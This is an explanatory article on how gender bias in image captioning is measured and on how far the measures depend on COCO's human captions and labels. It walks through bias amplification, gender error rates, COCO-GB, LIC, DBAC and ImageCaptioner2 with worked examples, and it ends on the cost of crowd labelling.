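# Measuring gender bias in image captioning without COCO's human annotations

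## What gender bias in a caption is and what measuring it requires

An image captioning model takes a photograph and returns a sentence describing it, such as "a man riding a wave on a surfboard". Earlier models did only this, but general vision-language models, which accept pictures and text together, can also describe a photograph on request. "Captioning model" here covers both kinds. A captioning model has a gender bias when the person's surroundings determine which gender word it writes, or when the person's gender changes what it writes about everything else.

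Most measurements of this bias rely on COCO Captions, a collection of photographs with captions written by people. Other people have labelled the gender of those who appear in the photographs. Whether a measurement could do without these human annotations depends on what they contribute to it.

A captioning model can learn gender bias from its training captions. Many captioning models write one word at a time. *Women Also Snowboard* (Hendricks, Burns and colleagues, 2018) starts from a model in which one network turns the photograph into numbers and a second network computes a probability for each possible next word, $p(w_t \mid w_0, \dots, w_{t-1}, I)$, where $I$ is the image and $w_0, \dots, w_{t-1}$ are the words so far. Training raises the probability of the words that people used in their captions. The formula doesn't require the model to base the word "man" on the pixels that show a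 person. If most training captions for snowboarding photographs contain "man", then writing "man" whenever a snowboard is in view is an easy way to lower the training error.

### COCO Captions

COCO stands for Common Objects in Context. Lin, Maire and colleagues gathered its 328,000 photographs for research on object recognition (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014). They wanted cluttered everyday scenes. Searching the photo-sharing site Flickr for "dog" alone tends to return large, centred dogs, so they searched for pairs of things, such as "dog + car". Paid workers marked which of 91 object categories each photograph contained and outlined each object. The average photograph contains 7.7 labelled objects. The 2014 release, which most bias research uses, has outlines for 80 of the categories.

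*Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) added the sentences a year later. Workers hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote them following seven instructions. These included describing all the important parts of the scene, skipping unimportant details, writing at least eight words and giving nobody a proper name. None of the instructions mentioned gender, so a worker looking at a woman with a motorcycle could write "woman", "person" or "mechanic".

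COCO's public release has five human-written captions for each of 82,783 training images and 40,504 validation images, about 120,000 photographs in all. These serve as reference captions when researchers compare a model's caption with them.

### Four captions for one photograph

Imagine a photograph of a woman repairing a motorcycle in a garage, and four captions that a model might produce for it:

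- "A woman repairing a motorcycle in a garage."
- "A man repairing a motorcycle in a garage."
- "A person repairing a motorcycle in a garage."
- "A woman posing next to a motorcycle."

The caption with "man" is a gender error because it gives the wrong gender for the person in the picture, and the motorcycle is a likely cause. *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) distinguishes two directions of bias. This one is context-to-gender bias, in which objects or setting determine the gender word. Skateboards in COCO appear with men more than 90% of the time, and one model tested in the paper wrote "a young boy riding a skateboard" for a girl.

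A single wrong gender word doesn't establish bias, since the person may be small or half hidden. A correct word can also result from bias. Hendricks and colleagues show a caption that correctly calls a tennis player a "man", although the image regions that mattered most for the word were outside the player, which they call being right for the wrong reasons. A model that writes "man" for every motorcycle will have a low error rate on a test set dominated by photographs of men with motorcycles. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) rearranged COCO so that the test images paired gender and context differently from the training images. Most captioning models then made many gender errors, especially on women.

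Gender-to-context bias occurs when a person's gender influences which objects, actions or traits a caption mentions. For example, "A woman posing next to a motorcycle" has the right gender but the wrong action if the woman is repairing the motorcycle. Hirota and colleagues report that "posing" occurs with women more than 60% of the time in the COCO training captions, even though COCO has about twice as many images of men as of women. In one of their examples, a model wrote that a man was wearing a "suit", where the corrected caption has "jacket". "Suit" occurs with men 82% of the time in the training set. Here too, one caption proves little, because some women do pose next to motorcycles. The bias only becomes visible when captions describe women as posing more often than the photographs show them posing.

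Reducing one bias can increase the other, so a measure that checks only gender words can miss the increase. Hendricks and colleagues' training method, Equalizer, pushes a model to base the gender word on the person's appearance. When Hirota and colleagues applied it to an older captioning model, gender errors fell from 14.6% to 7.8%. They also trained a classifier to predict the person's gender from the rest of the caption, with the gender words masked. The amount by which it scored higher on the model's captions than on human ones rose from 1.4 to 6.8.

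The remaining option is "person", which is never a gender error. Hendricks and colleagues prefer it wherever the gender is not obvious. In the garage photograph the gender is obvious, so "person" leaves out something that a sighted viewer can see.

### Who relies on the caption

Blind and low-vision people often rely on a caption in place of the picture. Screen readers read aloud the alt text, a description attached to an image on a web page, and software now writes much of it. Be My Eyes (2026), a company that connects blind users with sighted volunteers and also offers AI tools, announced in March 2026 that it had passed one million blind or low-vision users.

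These readers cannot independently confirm whether an AI description is accurate, as *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) notes. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) cites earlier work in which blind and low-vision people tended to trust AI-generated image descriptions on social media too much, and identified only about half of the errors when using object detection. Participants in a diary study, *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), were slightly sceptical, rating their trust in the descriptions at 3.75 out of 5 on average. But even a sceptical listener cannot tell from the sentence alone that "man" should have been "woman".

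Captions also affect the people in the photographs. For *It's Complicated* (2021), Bennett, Gleason and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users who were Black, Indigenous or other people of color, non-binary, or transgender. Participants wanted descriptions to say more about people's appearance than they currently do, but 24 of the 25 thought concrete details were more appropriate than identity labels when the describer cannot confirm someone's identity. Several had received wrong guesses from Seeing AI, a description app. It described one participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, as a 35-year-old woman in some photographs and a 50-year-old man in others.

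Companies differ on whether captions should use gender words. Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021) report in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* that Facebook kept gender words out of its automatic alt text, and that Google changed its image-labelling service in 2020 to return "person" instead of "man" or "woman". Facebook's list of permitted words did include "beard" and "jewelry", so its alt text could still convey a good deal about gender. Microsoft's captions contain "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" unless the developer asks for "person", according to its *Image captions (version 4.0)*.

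### Perceived gender

A gender label based on a photograph can only record perceived gender, which is an onlooker's judgement and may differ from the person's identity. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, collected such judgements for COCO. Workers saw one person at a time inside a blue box and chose male, female or "unsure". Three workers judged each person, and the majority answer became the label. Contradictory answers were most common for children, people with obscured faces, and people whose features went against gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair.

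If the woman in the garage has cropped hair and is bent over an engine, the workers may disagree about her gender, and her image will then be left out of the test set. In images like hers, a model would also be likely to infer gender from the motorcycle.

Nearly all of this research reduces gender to two categories. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) still do so in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, though they acknowledge that two categories do not capture the full spectrum of identities. Using two groups makes error rates easy to compare, but it also means that a non-binary person whom workers label "female" counts as correctly described when the caption uses "woman". The resulting scores therefore measure how well captions agree with onlookers' judgments of gender.

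### Five ingredients of a measurement

A researcher needs five things to measure the kind of bias in the motorcycle example. COCO provides some of them directly and others only after further work.

| Ingredient | In the motorcycle example | What COCO supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Women and men in comparable situations | About 120,000 captioned everyday photographs, with about two images of men for each image of a woman |
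| A gender label for each image | "Woman" | None directly: "person" is one of the 80 categories, "man" and "woman" are not |
| A record of what else is in the image | Motorcycle, garage, the act of repairing | Outlines for the 80 categories; actions and settings only where a human caption mentions them |
| A way to read the model's caption | A rule that classes "man" as masculine | None: researchers write their own word lists |
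| A baseline for an unbiased result | What the caption would be without the bias | Five human captions, if human usage is the standard |

Researchers have supplied the missing gender labels in two ways. Hendricks and colleagues used caption-derived labels: an image counts as "woman" if at least one of its human captions contains "woman" and none contains "man". Zhao and colleagues used crowd labels, which come from paid annotators who look at the person. Their 10,780 validation images with one clear crowd label are now a common test set. Caption-derived labels require no extra annotation, but they reflect the habits of the caption writers. In *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, Bhargava and Forsyth (2019) found captions that give the gender more likely in that context when the image doesn't show the person's gender.

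Reading gender from a caption involves choices. Xiang and colleagues, who test recent vision-language models, search each caption for words from a masculine and a feminine list. They use images of a single person, so a caption is an error if it has the wrong gender or both genders, and a caption with no gendered word counts as correct. By this rule, only one of the four motorcycle captions is an error, the one with "man". "Posing" passes, and so would "girl" for a grown woman, a mistake that Microsoft's *Overview* of its alt-text service warns developers about. Catching a stereotyped description requires looking at the nouns, verbs and adjectives around the gender word.

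The baseline is the hardest of the five to agree on, and the choice largely settles whether COCO's human annotations are needed:

- Equal error rates for women and men. The usual summary is the gender gap, the error rate on images of men minus the rate on images of women. This takes gender labels but no human captions.
- Human usage. Hendricks and colleagues give the example of umbrellas: if 70% of the training images with umbrellas include a woman and the model raises that to 85%, it has amplified the bias. Bias amplification needs a human starting figure, which in COCO comes from the captions or labels. A model that copies human stereotypes exactly gets a clean score.
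- Indifference when the evidence is gone. With the person hidden, "man" and "woman" should be equally probable. Equalizer's training builds on this idea. The test itself needs no gender label, only the person's outline, and Hendricks and colleagues point out that an automatic person detector could supply that for other collections.

### Embeddings, cosine similarity and CLIP

Several methods that avoid human labels rely on models that compare words with words, or words with images. They do so through embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a network computes for a word, a sentence or a picture, and training arranges these vectors so that related items point in similar directions. The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

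$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the embedding of "motorcycle" has a higher cosine similarity with the embedding of "man" than with that of "woman", the network has learned to associate motorcycles with men.

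An image-text matching model maps pictures and sentences into the same vector space. The best known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It has one encoder for images and one for text. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs (32,768 for CLIP) and computes the cosine similarity between every image and every text, $N^2$ in all. Training raises the similarities of the $N$ true pairs and lowers the other $N^2 - N$.

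The trained model can compare a photograph with any sentence. To label the person in the garage without a human annotator, a researcher embeds the photograph and the sentences "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", then keeps the sentence whose embedding has the higher cosine similarity to the photograph's. But the comparison uses the whole photograph, including the garage and motorcycle. If the web texts in CLIP's training data associated motorcycles with men, the label can contain the same context-to-gender bias that the researcher set out to measure.

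## Bias scores that use COCO's human captions and labels

The oldest of these scores is a count. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, counted how often each object in COCO appears with men and with women. (They are a different team from the one that later collected the crowd labels.) For an object $o$ and a gender $g$, the bias ratio is

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{c(o,\text{man}) + c(o,\text{woman})}$$

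where $c(o,g)$ is the number of images that contain both. COCO's object labels supply $o$. The gender is a caption-derived label, so it comes from the human captions. Zhao and colleagues removed objects that rarely appear with people, which left 66 of the 80 categories.

A trained model may reproduce these ratios or exaggerate them. Write $b^*$ for the ratio in the training images and $\tilde{b}$ for the ratio in the model's output on new images. The mean bias amplification is

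$$\frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{g} \; \sum_{o \,:\, b^*(o,g) > 1/2} \left[ \tilde{b}(o,g) - b^*(o,g) \right]$$

where $|O|$ is the number of objects. The condition under the second sum means that each object enters once, for the gender it already leans towards.

For example, a collection might contain only two objects, motorcycles and umbrellas. In training, motorcycles appear with 80 men and 20 women, a ratio of 0.80 towards men. On new images, the model outputs motorcycles with 45 men and 5 women, a ratio of 0.90 and an increase of 0.10. Umbrellas appear in training with 60 women and 40 men, a ratio of 0.60 towards women. On new images, the model outputs them with 33 women and 27 men, a ratio of 0.55 and a decrease of 0.05. The mean amplification is (0.10 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.025.

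The new images need no human labels here because both counts come from the model's output. But the comparison is fair only if the new images have the same mix of people and objects as the training images. If nine out of ten people with motorcycles in the new set really were men, even a perfectly accurate model would show an amplification of 0.10.

On COCO, Zhao and colleagues found a mean bias amplification of 0.036, with bias amplified for 65.67% of objects. (Their results table has slightly different averages, 0.032 on the development images and 0.040 on the test images.) For objects already strongly associated with one gender, with a ratio above 0.7, the mean amplification was 0.081. The bias towards men increased by more than 0.100 for both keyboards and computer mice. These are not captioning results, because the model listed objects and a gender for each photograph and wrote no sentences.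 The score can also be used on datasets other than COCO. The same team found a mean amplification of 0.050 on imSitu, a collection with human labels for who performs each activity.

The threshold of one half is a problem in COCO because the dataset has 2.25 times as many men as women (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022, *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*). An object unrelated to gender would therefore have a ratio of about 0.69 and count as leaning towards men. A later version, directional bias amplification, counts an object and a gender as associated only if they occur together more often than their separate frequencies predict. It also separates the probability of a gender given an object from the probability of an object given a gender.

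Hendricks and colleagues extended this counting to captions. They divided the number of captions that mention both a man and an object by the number that mention that object and any person, including neutral words such as "person". For motorcycles, the ratio was 0.40 in the human captions and 0.81 in the captions of an ordinary model. Equalizer, their debiased model, lowered it to 0.65. Because the human captions are the standard, their wording affects how biased a model appears. An annotator who writes "rider" instead of "man" lowers the human ratio and makes the model look more biased.

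Counting words also ignores what the sentence means. Hirota and colleagues note that "cooking" and "making dinner" count as different activities, while "a man is cooking" and "a man is not cooking" count as the same one.

### Gender error and gender ratio

The gender error rate comes from judging each generated caption on its own. The only human annotation it requires is a gender label for each test image. Hendricks and colleagues derive these labels from COCO's human captions.

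Hendricks and colleagues' ordinary model had an overall error rate of 12.83%. The rate was 34.11% on images of women and 4.23% on images of men, a gender gap of −29.9 points. Women made up only about a quarter of the test images, so errors on women had little weight in the total. When Hendricks and colleagues tested the same model on 500 images of each gender, its error rate was 19.30%.

Equalizer cut the error rate on women by 21 points, to 12.99%. The share of correct gender words rose by roughly 11 points and the share of neutral words by 10. On men, the error rate hardly changed (4.61%), but the share of correct gender words dropped from 75% to 59% because the model used neutral words such as "person" much more often. Whether this shift is an improvement depends on whether the gender was visible in those photographs. The error rate never counts neutral words as errors, even when the gender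 is visible, so a model with no gendered words in its vocabulary would have an error rate of zero.

To deal with this, Hendricks and colleagues counted how many of an image's five captions mentioned gender. If four did, the gender was probably easy to see and worth saying; if only one did, perhaps not. They set a threshold, treated images below it as "gender neutral", and scored the models on three classes. Equalizer did worse than the alternatives with a threshold of one caption, but better with a threshold of three, a majority of the annotators. A single gender label per image cannot replace the captions here, because the method needs several people to have described the same photograph independently.

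The gender ratio is a cruder measure that divides the number of captions with feminine words by the number with masculine words and compares the result with the same ratio in the human captions. The ordinary model's ratio was 0.14 too low on the usual test images and 0.51 too low on the balanced ones, while Equalizer's was off by 0.03 and 0.13. A correct ratio guarantees very little, because a model that called every man a woman and every woman a man in a balanced test set would still match the human ratio exactly, even though all its gender words were wrong.

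Hendricks and colleagues also computed a heat map of the image regions that most affected the word "man" or "woman", and used COCO's outlines of people to test whether the map's highest point fell inside the person. It did for 37.0% of images with the ordinary model and 47.5% with the debiased model, Equalizer, compared with 21.0% for a random point. If such heat maps can be trusted, even Equalizer's strongest evidence lay outside the person about half the time.

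### COCO-GB: changing the test images

A test set with equal numbers of men and women can still show the men on surfboards and the women in kitchens. A model that guesses gender from the surroundings would then do well. Tang and colleagues built two rearranged versions of COCO, COCO-GB V1 and V2, to remove this advantage.

V1 keeps the original training images, so researchers can test existing models on it without retraining them. Its test set contains 500 photographs of women and 500 of men, chosen from the test images of a widely used split to make each object appear about equally often with either gender. The average bias ratio towards men fell from 0.65 to 0.52. V2 requires retraining because it moves the photographs with the most gender-skewed objects into the test set, so that models are tested on combinations that were rare in their training, such as women with skateboards.

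Both versions use object labels for balancing, and gender labels for balancing and scoring. Tang and colleagues derived the gender labels from the captions and kept only images of one person. Three evaluators checked a sample and agreed with 92% of the "women" labels and 95% of the "men" labels.

The older captioning models tested had an average gender error of 7.7% on the original test images and 12.1% on the V1 set. The error of one model, AdapAtt, rose from 5.5% to 15.3%. It described 26.8% of the women in the V1 set as men, and 3.8% of the men as women.

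AdapAtt nevertheless had respectable scores for caption quality. The standard quality scores, BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr, measure how much a caption's wording overlaps with the human reference captions, and one wrong noun in a ten-word sentence reduces overlap only slightly. AdapAtt scored 98.2 on CIDEr, ahead of a simpler model, FC, which scored 95.8 but made far fewer errors on women (14.8%). When Tang and colleagues trained models directly to raise CIDEr, the score rose, but the error on women in three of the four models also rose, by 5.1 points on average. Measuring only overlap with COCO's human captions is therefore a poor way to detect gender errors.

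### LIC: predicting gender from the rest of the sentence

To measure bias in the words around the gender word, such as "posing" in the motorcycle example, Hirota and colleagues hide the gender words and test whether a classifier can still tell which gender the caption describes. Their score, Leakage for Image Captioning or LIC, takes four steps:

1. Replace every gendered word, from "woman" and "he" to "waitress" and "cowboy", with the same placeholder, in the human captions and the model's captions alike.
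2. Replace every word in the human captions that the model never uses with a marker for an unknown word.
3. Train one classifier on the human captions and another on the model's captions. Each predicts the crowd label of the image from the masked sentence.
4. Score both classifiers on captions held back from training, and subtract.

For a model caption $\hat{y}$ of an image with crowd label $a$, let $\hat{f}(\hat{y})$ be the gender that the classifier predicts and $\hat{s}_a(\hat{y})$ the probability it gives to the labelled gender. For human captions, an asterisk marks the version with unknown words replaced. Over $N$ captions on each side,

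$$\text{LIC}_M = \frac{1}{N}\sum \hat{s}_a(\hat{y}) \, \mathbb{1}[\hat{f}(\hat{y}) = a], \qquad \text{LIC}_D = \frac{1}{N}\sum s^*_a(y^*) \, \mathbb{1}[f^*(y^*) = a]$$

$$\text{LIC} = \text{LIC}_M - \text{LIC}_D$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong. Papers usually multiply the results by 100. If the sentences contained no information about gender, the classifier would be right half the time and give each prediction a probability of 0.5, for a score of 25. A positive LIC means the model's captions reveal more about gender than the human captions do.

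Suppose a person wrote "A woman repairing a motorcycle in a garage" and the model wrote "A woman posing next to a motorcycle" for an image whose crowd label is "female". Masking changes the sentences to "A GENDER repairing a motorcycle in a garage" and "A GENDER posing next to a motorcycle". If the first classifier gives "female" a probability of 0.30 for the human sentence, it wrongly predicts "male", so the sentence contributes 0. If the second classifier has learned to associate "posing" with women and gives "female" a probability of 0.80 for the model's sentence, it is right, so the sentence contributes 0.80. The difference for this image is 0.80, or 80 on the usual scale. LIC is the average difference over the whole test set, which includes many images with negative differences.

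If the model had written "A man posing next to a motorcycle", the masked sentence and its contribution to the score would have been the same. LIC measures gender-to-context bias and cannot detect gender errors.

The experiments used the crowd-labelled subset. A selection with equal numbers of each gender gave 5,966 images for training the classifiers and 662 for testing. The nine captioning models, published between 2015 and 2020, are of historical interest now, but the pattern in their scores matters for choosing a measure:

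| Captioning model | Gender error (%) | Co-occurrence amplification (× 100) | LIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 14.3 | 4.25 | 3.7 |
| SAT | 7.3 | 1.14 | 5.1 |
| FC | 10.1 | 4.01 | 8.6 |
| Att2in | 4.1 | 0.32 | 7.6 |
| UpDn | 3.7 | 2.78 | 9.0 |
| Transformer | 3.6 | 1.22 | 8.7 |
| Oscar | 1.4 | 1.52 | 9.2 |
| NIC+ (NIC with extra training) | 12.9 | 6.07 | 7.2 |
| NIC+ with Equalizer | 7.7 | 5.08 | 11.8 |

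Oscar made the fewest gender errors and had the second-highest LIC. NIC made the most errors and had the lowest LIC. Equalizer again reduced gender errors but increased gender-to-context bias, and it had the highest LIC. Hirota and colleagues suspect that Equalizer pushes the model towards words that strongly suggest the chosen gender, even when the photograph doesn't show what those words describe.

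The human captions themselves scored about 39, well above 25, so they already contain a lot of information about gender. Some of that information comes from accurate description. If more of the women in the photographs wear dresses, a truthful caption that mentions a dress helps the classifier. A researcher with gender labels but no human captions could still compute $\text{LIC}_M$, but couldn't tell how much of a score of 48 came from real differences between the photographs. Subtracting the human captions' score addresses this problem, assuming people mention dresses and tools about as often as an unbiased describer would.

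Hirota and colleagues also hid parts of the images, again using COCO's annotations, to find out where the gender clues come from. For Oscar, hiding the object most correlated with gender lowered $\text{LIC}_M$ only from 48.5 to 46.2. Hiding the person lowered it to 39.7, and hiding both lowered it to 39.0. They conclude that the language side of the model produces much of the bias. That may be right, but the rest of the scene, such as a kitchen, was still visible and could account for some of the remaining 14 points above chance.

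### The text encoder and the vocabulary

LIC scores depend on two technical choices unrelated to the captioning model. One is the encoder, the network that turns each masked caption into a vector for the classifier. Hirota and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word, and trained it from scratch because pretrained encoders have their own gender associations. They repeated the test with BERT, a pretrained language model, and NIC still scored lowest and Equalizer highest. But with a BERT that they trained further on the captions, NIC scored −0.8 instead of 3.7, so the result changed from bias amplification to a slight reduction.

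Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) tested this more thoroughly in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, with thirteen captioning models and ten encoders. Their LIC scores for gender show that changing the encoder can greatly change how the models rank. Oscar had the second-lowest bias of the thirteen with an LSTM that processes captions from left to right, but the highest with one that processes them in both directions. FC moved from second-highest to lowest. There is no ethical reason to prefer either encoder, but the choice determines whether Oscar or FC appears more biased.

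LIC also substitutes one unknown marker for every word in the human captions that the captioning model never uses. Nair and colleagues call this constant substitution. People have larger vocabularies than captioning models, and rare words give a classifier extra clues. Without the correction, the human captions would look too revealing and the model's amplification would look too small.

They object that constant substitution erases too much. In their example, the human captions describe someone changing a tire and someone changing a diaper, and the captioning model uses neither word. The substitution makes the two sentences identical, which removes a strong clue to gender from the human captions. The bias score for the human captions is then too low, and the measured amplification is too high.

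Their alternative, contextual substitution, replaces a word the model doesn't use with the nearest word it does use, measured by the distance between word embeddings. "Tire" becomes "wheel" and "diaper" becomes "underpants". If no word is near enough, the unknown marker remains. On average, this raised LIC's score for the human captions by 4.3% with GloVe embeddings and by 6.4% with FastText. The altered captions also stayed closer to the originals. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the embeddings come from large bodies of text and contain gender associations too, so the correction can bring in some outside bias.

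### DBAC: separating the two directions

LIC gives a single number, while Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning (DBAC, or DPAC in early versions of the paper), a score from Nair and colleagues, gives one for each direction of bias. If a model writes "a woman is holding a knife", the knife may have made "woman" more likely, or the woman may have made "knife" more likely. Nair and colleagues separate the two because the remedies differ. The model needs more training images of men with knives in the first case and more images of women with other objects in the second.

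For gender-to-context bias, the procedure begins as in LIC. It hides the gender words, aligns the vocabularies and trains a classifier to predict the gender label $a$. Let $Q_H$ and $Q_M$ measure how well this works on the human and the model captions. Each is roughly a probability of the gender given the sentence. To measure how gender affects the sentence, the condition has to be the other way round, and Bayes' theorem reverses it: multiply by the probability of the sentence and divide by the probability of the gender. Since the probability of a whole sentence is hard to define, Nair and colleagues substitute the frequency of the object word $t$, for instance "guitar", in the human captions, and its frequency $\hat{t}$ in the model's captions:

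$$\omega_H = Q_H \cdot \frac{P(t)}{P(a)}, \qquad \omega_M = Q_M \cdot \frac{P(\hat{t})}{P(a)}, \qquad \text{DBAC} = \frac{\omega_M - \omega_H}{\omega_M + \omega_H + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The result lies between −1 and 1, and positive values mean amplification. For context-to-gender bias, the procedure hides the object words instead ("a man with a ..."), and the classifier predicts the object. Together, the two values require human captions, gender labels and object labels, which is more of COCO than any score above uses.

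The substitution of a word for a sentence has consequences that a small calculation brings out. Suppose the classifier's quality is 0.60 on human captions and 0.70 on the model's, so the model's captions reveal gender more clearly. Suppose also that people mention a guitar in 2% of captions and the model in 1%. $P(a)$ cancels, and

$$\text{DBAC} \approx \frac{0.70 \times 0.01 - 0.60 \times 0.02}{0.70 \times 0.01 + 0.60 \times 0.02} = \frac{-0.005}{0.019} \approx -0.26$$

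The score indicates less bias because the model mentions guitars half as often. In the published results, all thirteen models have negative gender-to-context scores, from −8.87 to −76.06 on a scale of 100. Nair and colleagues take this to mean that the models choose objects more fairly than people do. Captions that leave objects out would also produce negative scores.

Nair and colleagues support DBAC with three experiments. In the first, they picked human captions in which men and women appeared equally often with a bed, a frisbee and an umbrella, but with different verbs. In the mildest version, for the bed, 30 of 50 men were lying and 20 sitting, with the numbers reversed for women. Two older directional scores, which use only gender and object, showed no bias. DBAC's component for human captions rose from 0.64 to 0.89 as the imbalance grew from 30:20 to 45:5. Those values are about right,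 since guessing gender from the verb alone would be correct 60% of the time at 30:20 and 90% at 45:5. LIC's human score also showed bias, but it didn't rise steadily (0.65, 0.60, 0.60, 0.72).

The second experiment hid more and more of the people in the photographs and had the captioning model BLIP describe what was left. BLIP should then depend more on objects when it picks a gender word, and a heat-map analysis supported this, with the share of relevant pixels outside the person rising from 67% to 75%. The context-to-gender score also rose, from 9.98 to 33.42, while LIC went from 11.26 to 8.95, 10.78 and 0.14. This is a convincing test of direction for DBAC, but a slightly unfair one for LIC, which hides the gender word and was never meant to measure how the model picked it. The human captions stayed the same throughout and describe the complete photographs, so the rising score compares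 people who could see the person with a model that saw less and less of the person.

In the third experiment, DBAC varied much less than LIC from one encoder to another. Nair and colleagues measured this with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which was lower for DBAC by an average of 84.5% with encoders trained from scratch and 69.9% with pretrained ones. This statistic exaggerates the difference because it becomes very large when the mean is close to zero. For example, Oscar's LIC scores average almost exactly zero across the six encoders trained from scratch, so their coefficient of variation is 32.52.

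The sign of a DBAC score can also depend on whether the encoder was pretrained, which the separate averages do not show. For six of the thirteen models, including LLaVA, Florence and NIC with Equalizer, the context-to-gender score has one sign with all the encoders trained from scratch and the opposite sign with all the pretrained ones. Florence, for example, ranges from −0.19 to −0.06 in the first group and from 0.08 to 0.12 in the second. Nair and colleagues conclude that users can pick any encoder, but their results support this only within each group. Even with the same encoder, the signs for Att2In and BLIP differ between the paper's tables. The paper finds that eight of the thirteen models amplify context-to-gender bias, but it is therefore somewhat uncertain which eight.

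Three of the thirteen models, LLaVA, BakLLaVA and Florence, were not trained on COCO's captions. Nair and colleagues note that these models' scores therefore measure only how their captions differ from those of COCO's annotators, not bias amplification. The same applies to LIC and co-occurrence. COCO's human captions are just one possible standard for judging a model trained on other data, not the source of its bias.

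### ImageCaptioner2: adding the image

LIC and DBAC use classifiers trained on sentences alone. Bakr, Sun and colleagues (2023) argue in *ImageCaptioner2* that a score for image captioning should include the image. They replace the text classifier with a second captioning model, which receives the photograph with the person covered, the caption with the gender words hidden, and a prompt such as "Therefore, the gender is". They train this model to complete the prompt with the labelled gender.

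The bias score is the average probability that the judge gives to the correct answer $A$:

$$B = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x_m, I_m) \in \mathcal{D}} P(A \mid x_m T, I_m)$$

Here $x_m$ is the masked caption, $T$ the prompt, $I_m$ the masked image and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of captioned images. As in LIC, Bakr and colleagues compute $B$ for the model's captions and for the human captions and take the difference. Unlike LIC, $B$ includes the probability of the labelled gender even when the prediction is wrong. LIC scores a caption 0.51 if its labelled gender gets a probability of 0.51, but 0 if the probability is 0.49, although both captions are close to neutral. Without this jump, a set of captions with no trace of gender scores 50.

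All nine of the older captioning models also amplified gender bias by this measure, with scores from 1.64 (SAT) to 6.64 (UpDn). Equalizer did better than it had under LIC. The results were also more consistent, since the conclusion about whether a model amplifies bias was the same with two different judges, while under LIC it changed for one model in nine. However, two judges are a small sample, given how LIC's results varied across ten encoders.

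Bakr and colleagues replaced one of COCO's annotations, the outlines needed to cover the person in an image, with the output of two automatic person detectors. The scores changed by at most half a point. Using detectors removes the need to outline people in new photographs, but it doesn't make the method independent of COCO, since such detectors have usually been trained on COCO's outlines.

They also ran the score on two versions of ArtEmis, a collection of captioned artworks, to measure emotion bias rather than gender bias. The procedure hid the emotional words in each caption, and the judge then predicted the emotion that an annotator had attached to the painting. Each artwork has about eight human captions as well as emotion labels. The method can therefore be used outside COCO, but only on collections with the same kinds of annotation.

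Nair and colleagues reject the measure because it mixes the bias in the image with the bias in the caption. Even with the woman covered, the judge may predict "male" from the garage alone. Bakr and colleagues could reply that subtraction should remove the photograph's effect, since the judge has the same photograph for the human caption and the model caption. That would work if the effects of the photograph and the caption simply added up. But when the judge can already predict a gender confidently from the photograph, the caption has little room to change the judge's probability, and a stereotyped caption may add almost nothing to the score.

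To test which score is better, Bakr and colleagues compared both with human judgement on a set of images called AnonymousBench. Annotators wrote 500 descriptions of scenes with anonymous people, an image generator produced ten pictures for each, and the annotators kept about 1,000 in which they could not tell the person's gender or race. Nine captioning models then described these pictures. Since no gender was visible, a good caption would say "person", and the human score was how often someone could work out a gender from the caption. Across the nine models, this score had a correlation of 0.80 with ImageCaptioner2 and 0.54 with LIC.

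Nine models are a small sample for a correlation, and ImageCaptioner2 correlates better than LIC with the human scores only if Oscar is included. Oscar had the lowest human score, the lowest ImageCaptioner2 score and a middling LIC score. Without Oscar, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.69 for ImageCaptioner2 and 0.77 for LIC.

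## Cost and errors of the human annotations

In *Women Wearing Lipstick*, Sabir and Padró (2023) give two reasons for measuring gender bias without COCO's annotations. In an appendix, they describe the human-annotated COCO Captions as a "closed domain", in contrast to real-world data. They also object that LIC, a score based on predicting gender from masked captions, depends on costly crowd labels and so doesn't scale to other domains. Their own Gender Score uses pretrained models instead. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) also say that labelled datasets are too expensive to create for every application.

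Both teams nevertheless tested their own methods on COCO images. The "closed domain" objection also applies to any annotated collection, since each covers only the photographs that someone chose. A hospital that wants to know how a captioning model describes its staff could pay people to annotate its own photographs, and that closed domain would suit its purpose. Whether the hospital could afford this would depend on how many hours the work takes and what the annotators are paid.

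### What the crowd labels cost

Zhao et al. (2021), who made the crowd labels, started with COCO's 40,504 validation images. They kept only people whose bounding box (the rectangle around the person) covered at least 5,500 pixels, because workers can't reliably judge smaller figures. This left 15,762 images and 28,315 people. Three Mechanical Turk workers, paid $10 an hour, labelled each person's gender and skin colour.

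Only workers with more than 1,000 completed tasks and a 98% acceptance rate could take part. Each batch of 50 images included five whose answers the team had already agreed on, and workers had to get these right before submitting the batch. The team also obtained approval from an ethics board.

The cost of the gender labels depends mainly on how long one judgement takes. At 10 seconds each,

$$\frac{28{,}315 \times 3 \times 10 \text{ seconds}}{3{,}600} \approx 236 \text{ hours}$$

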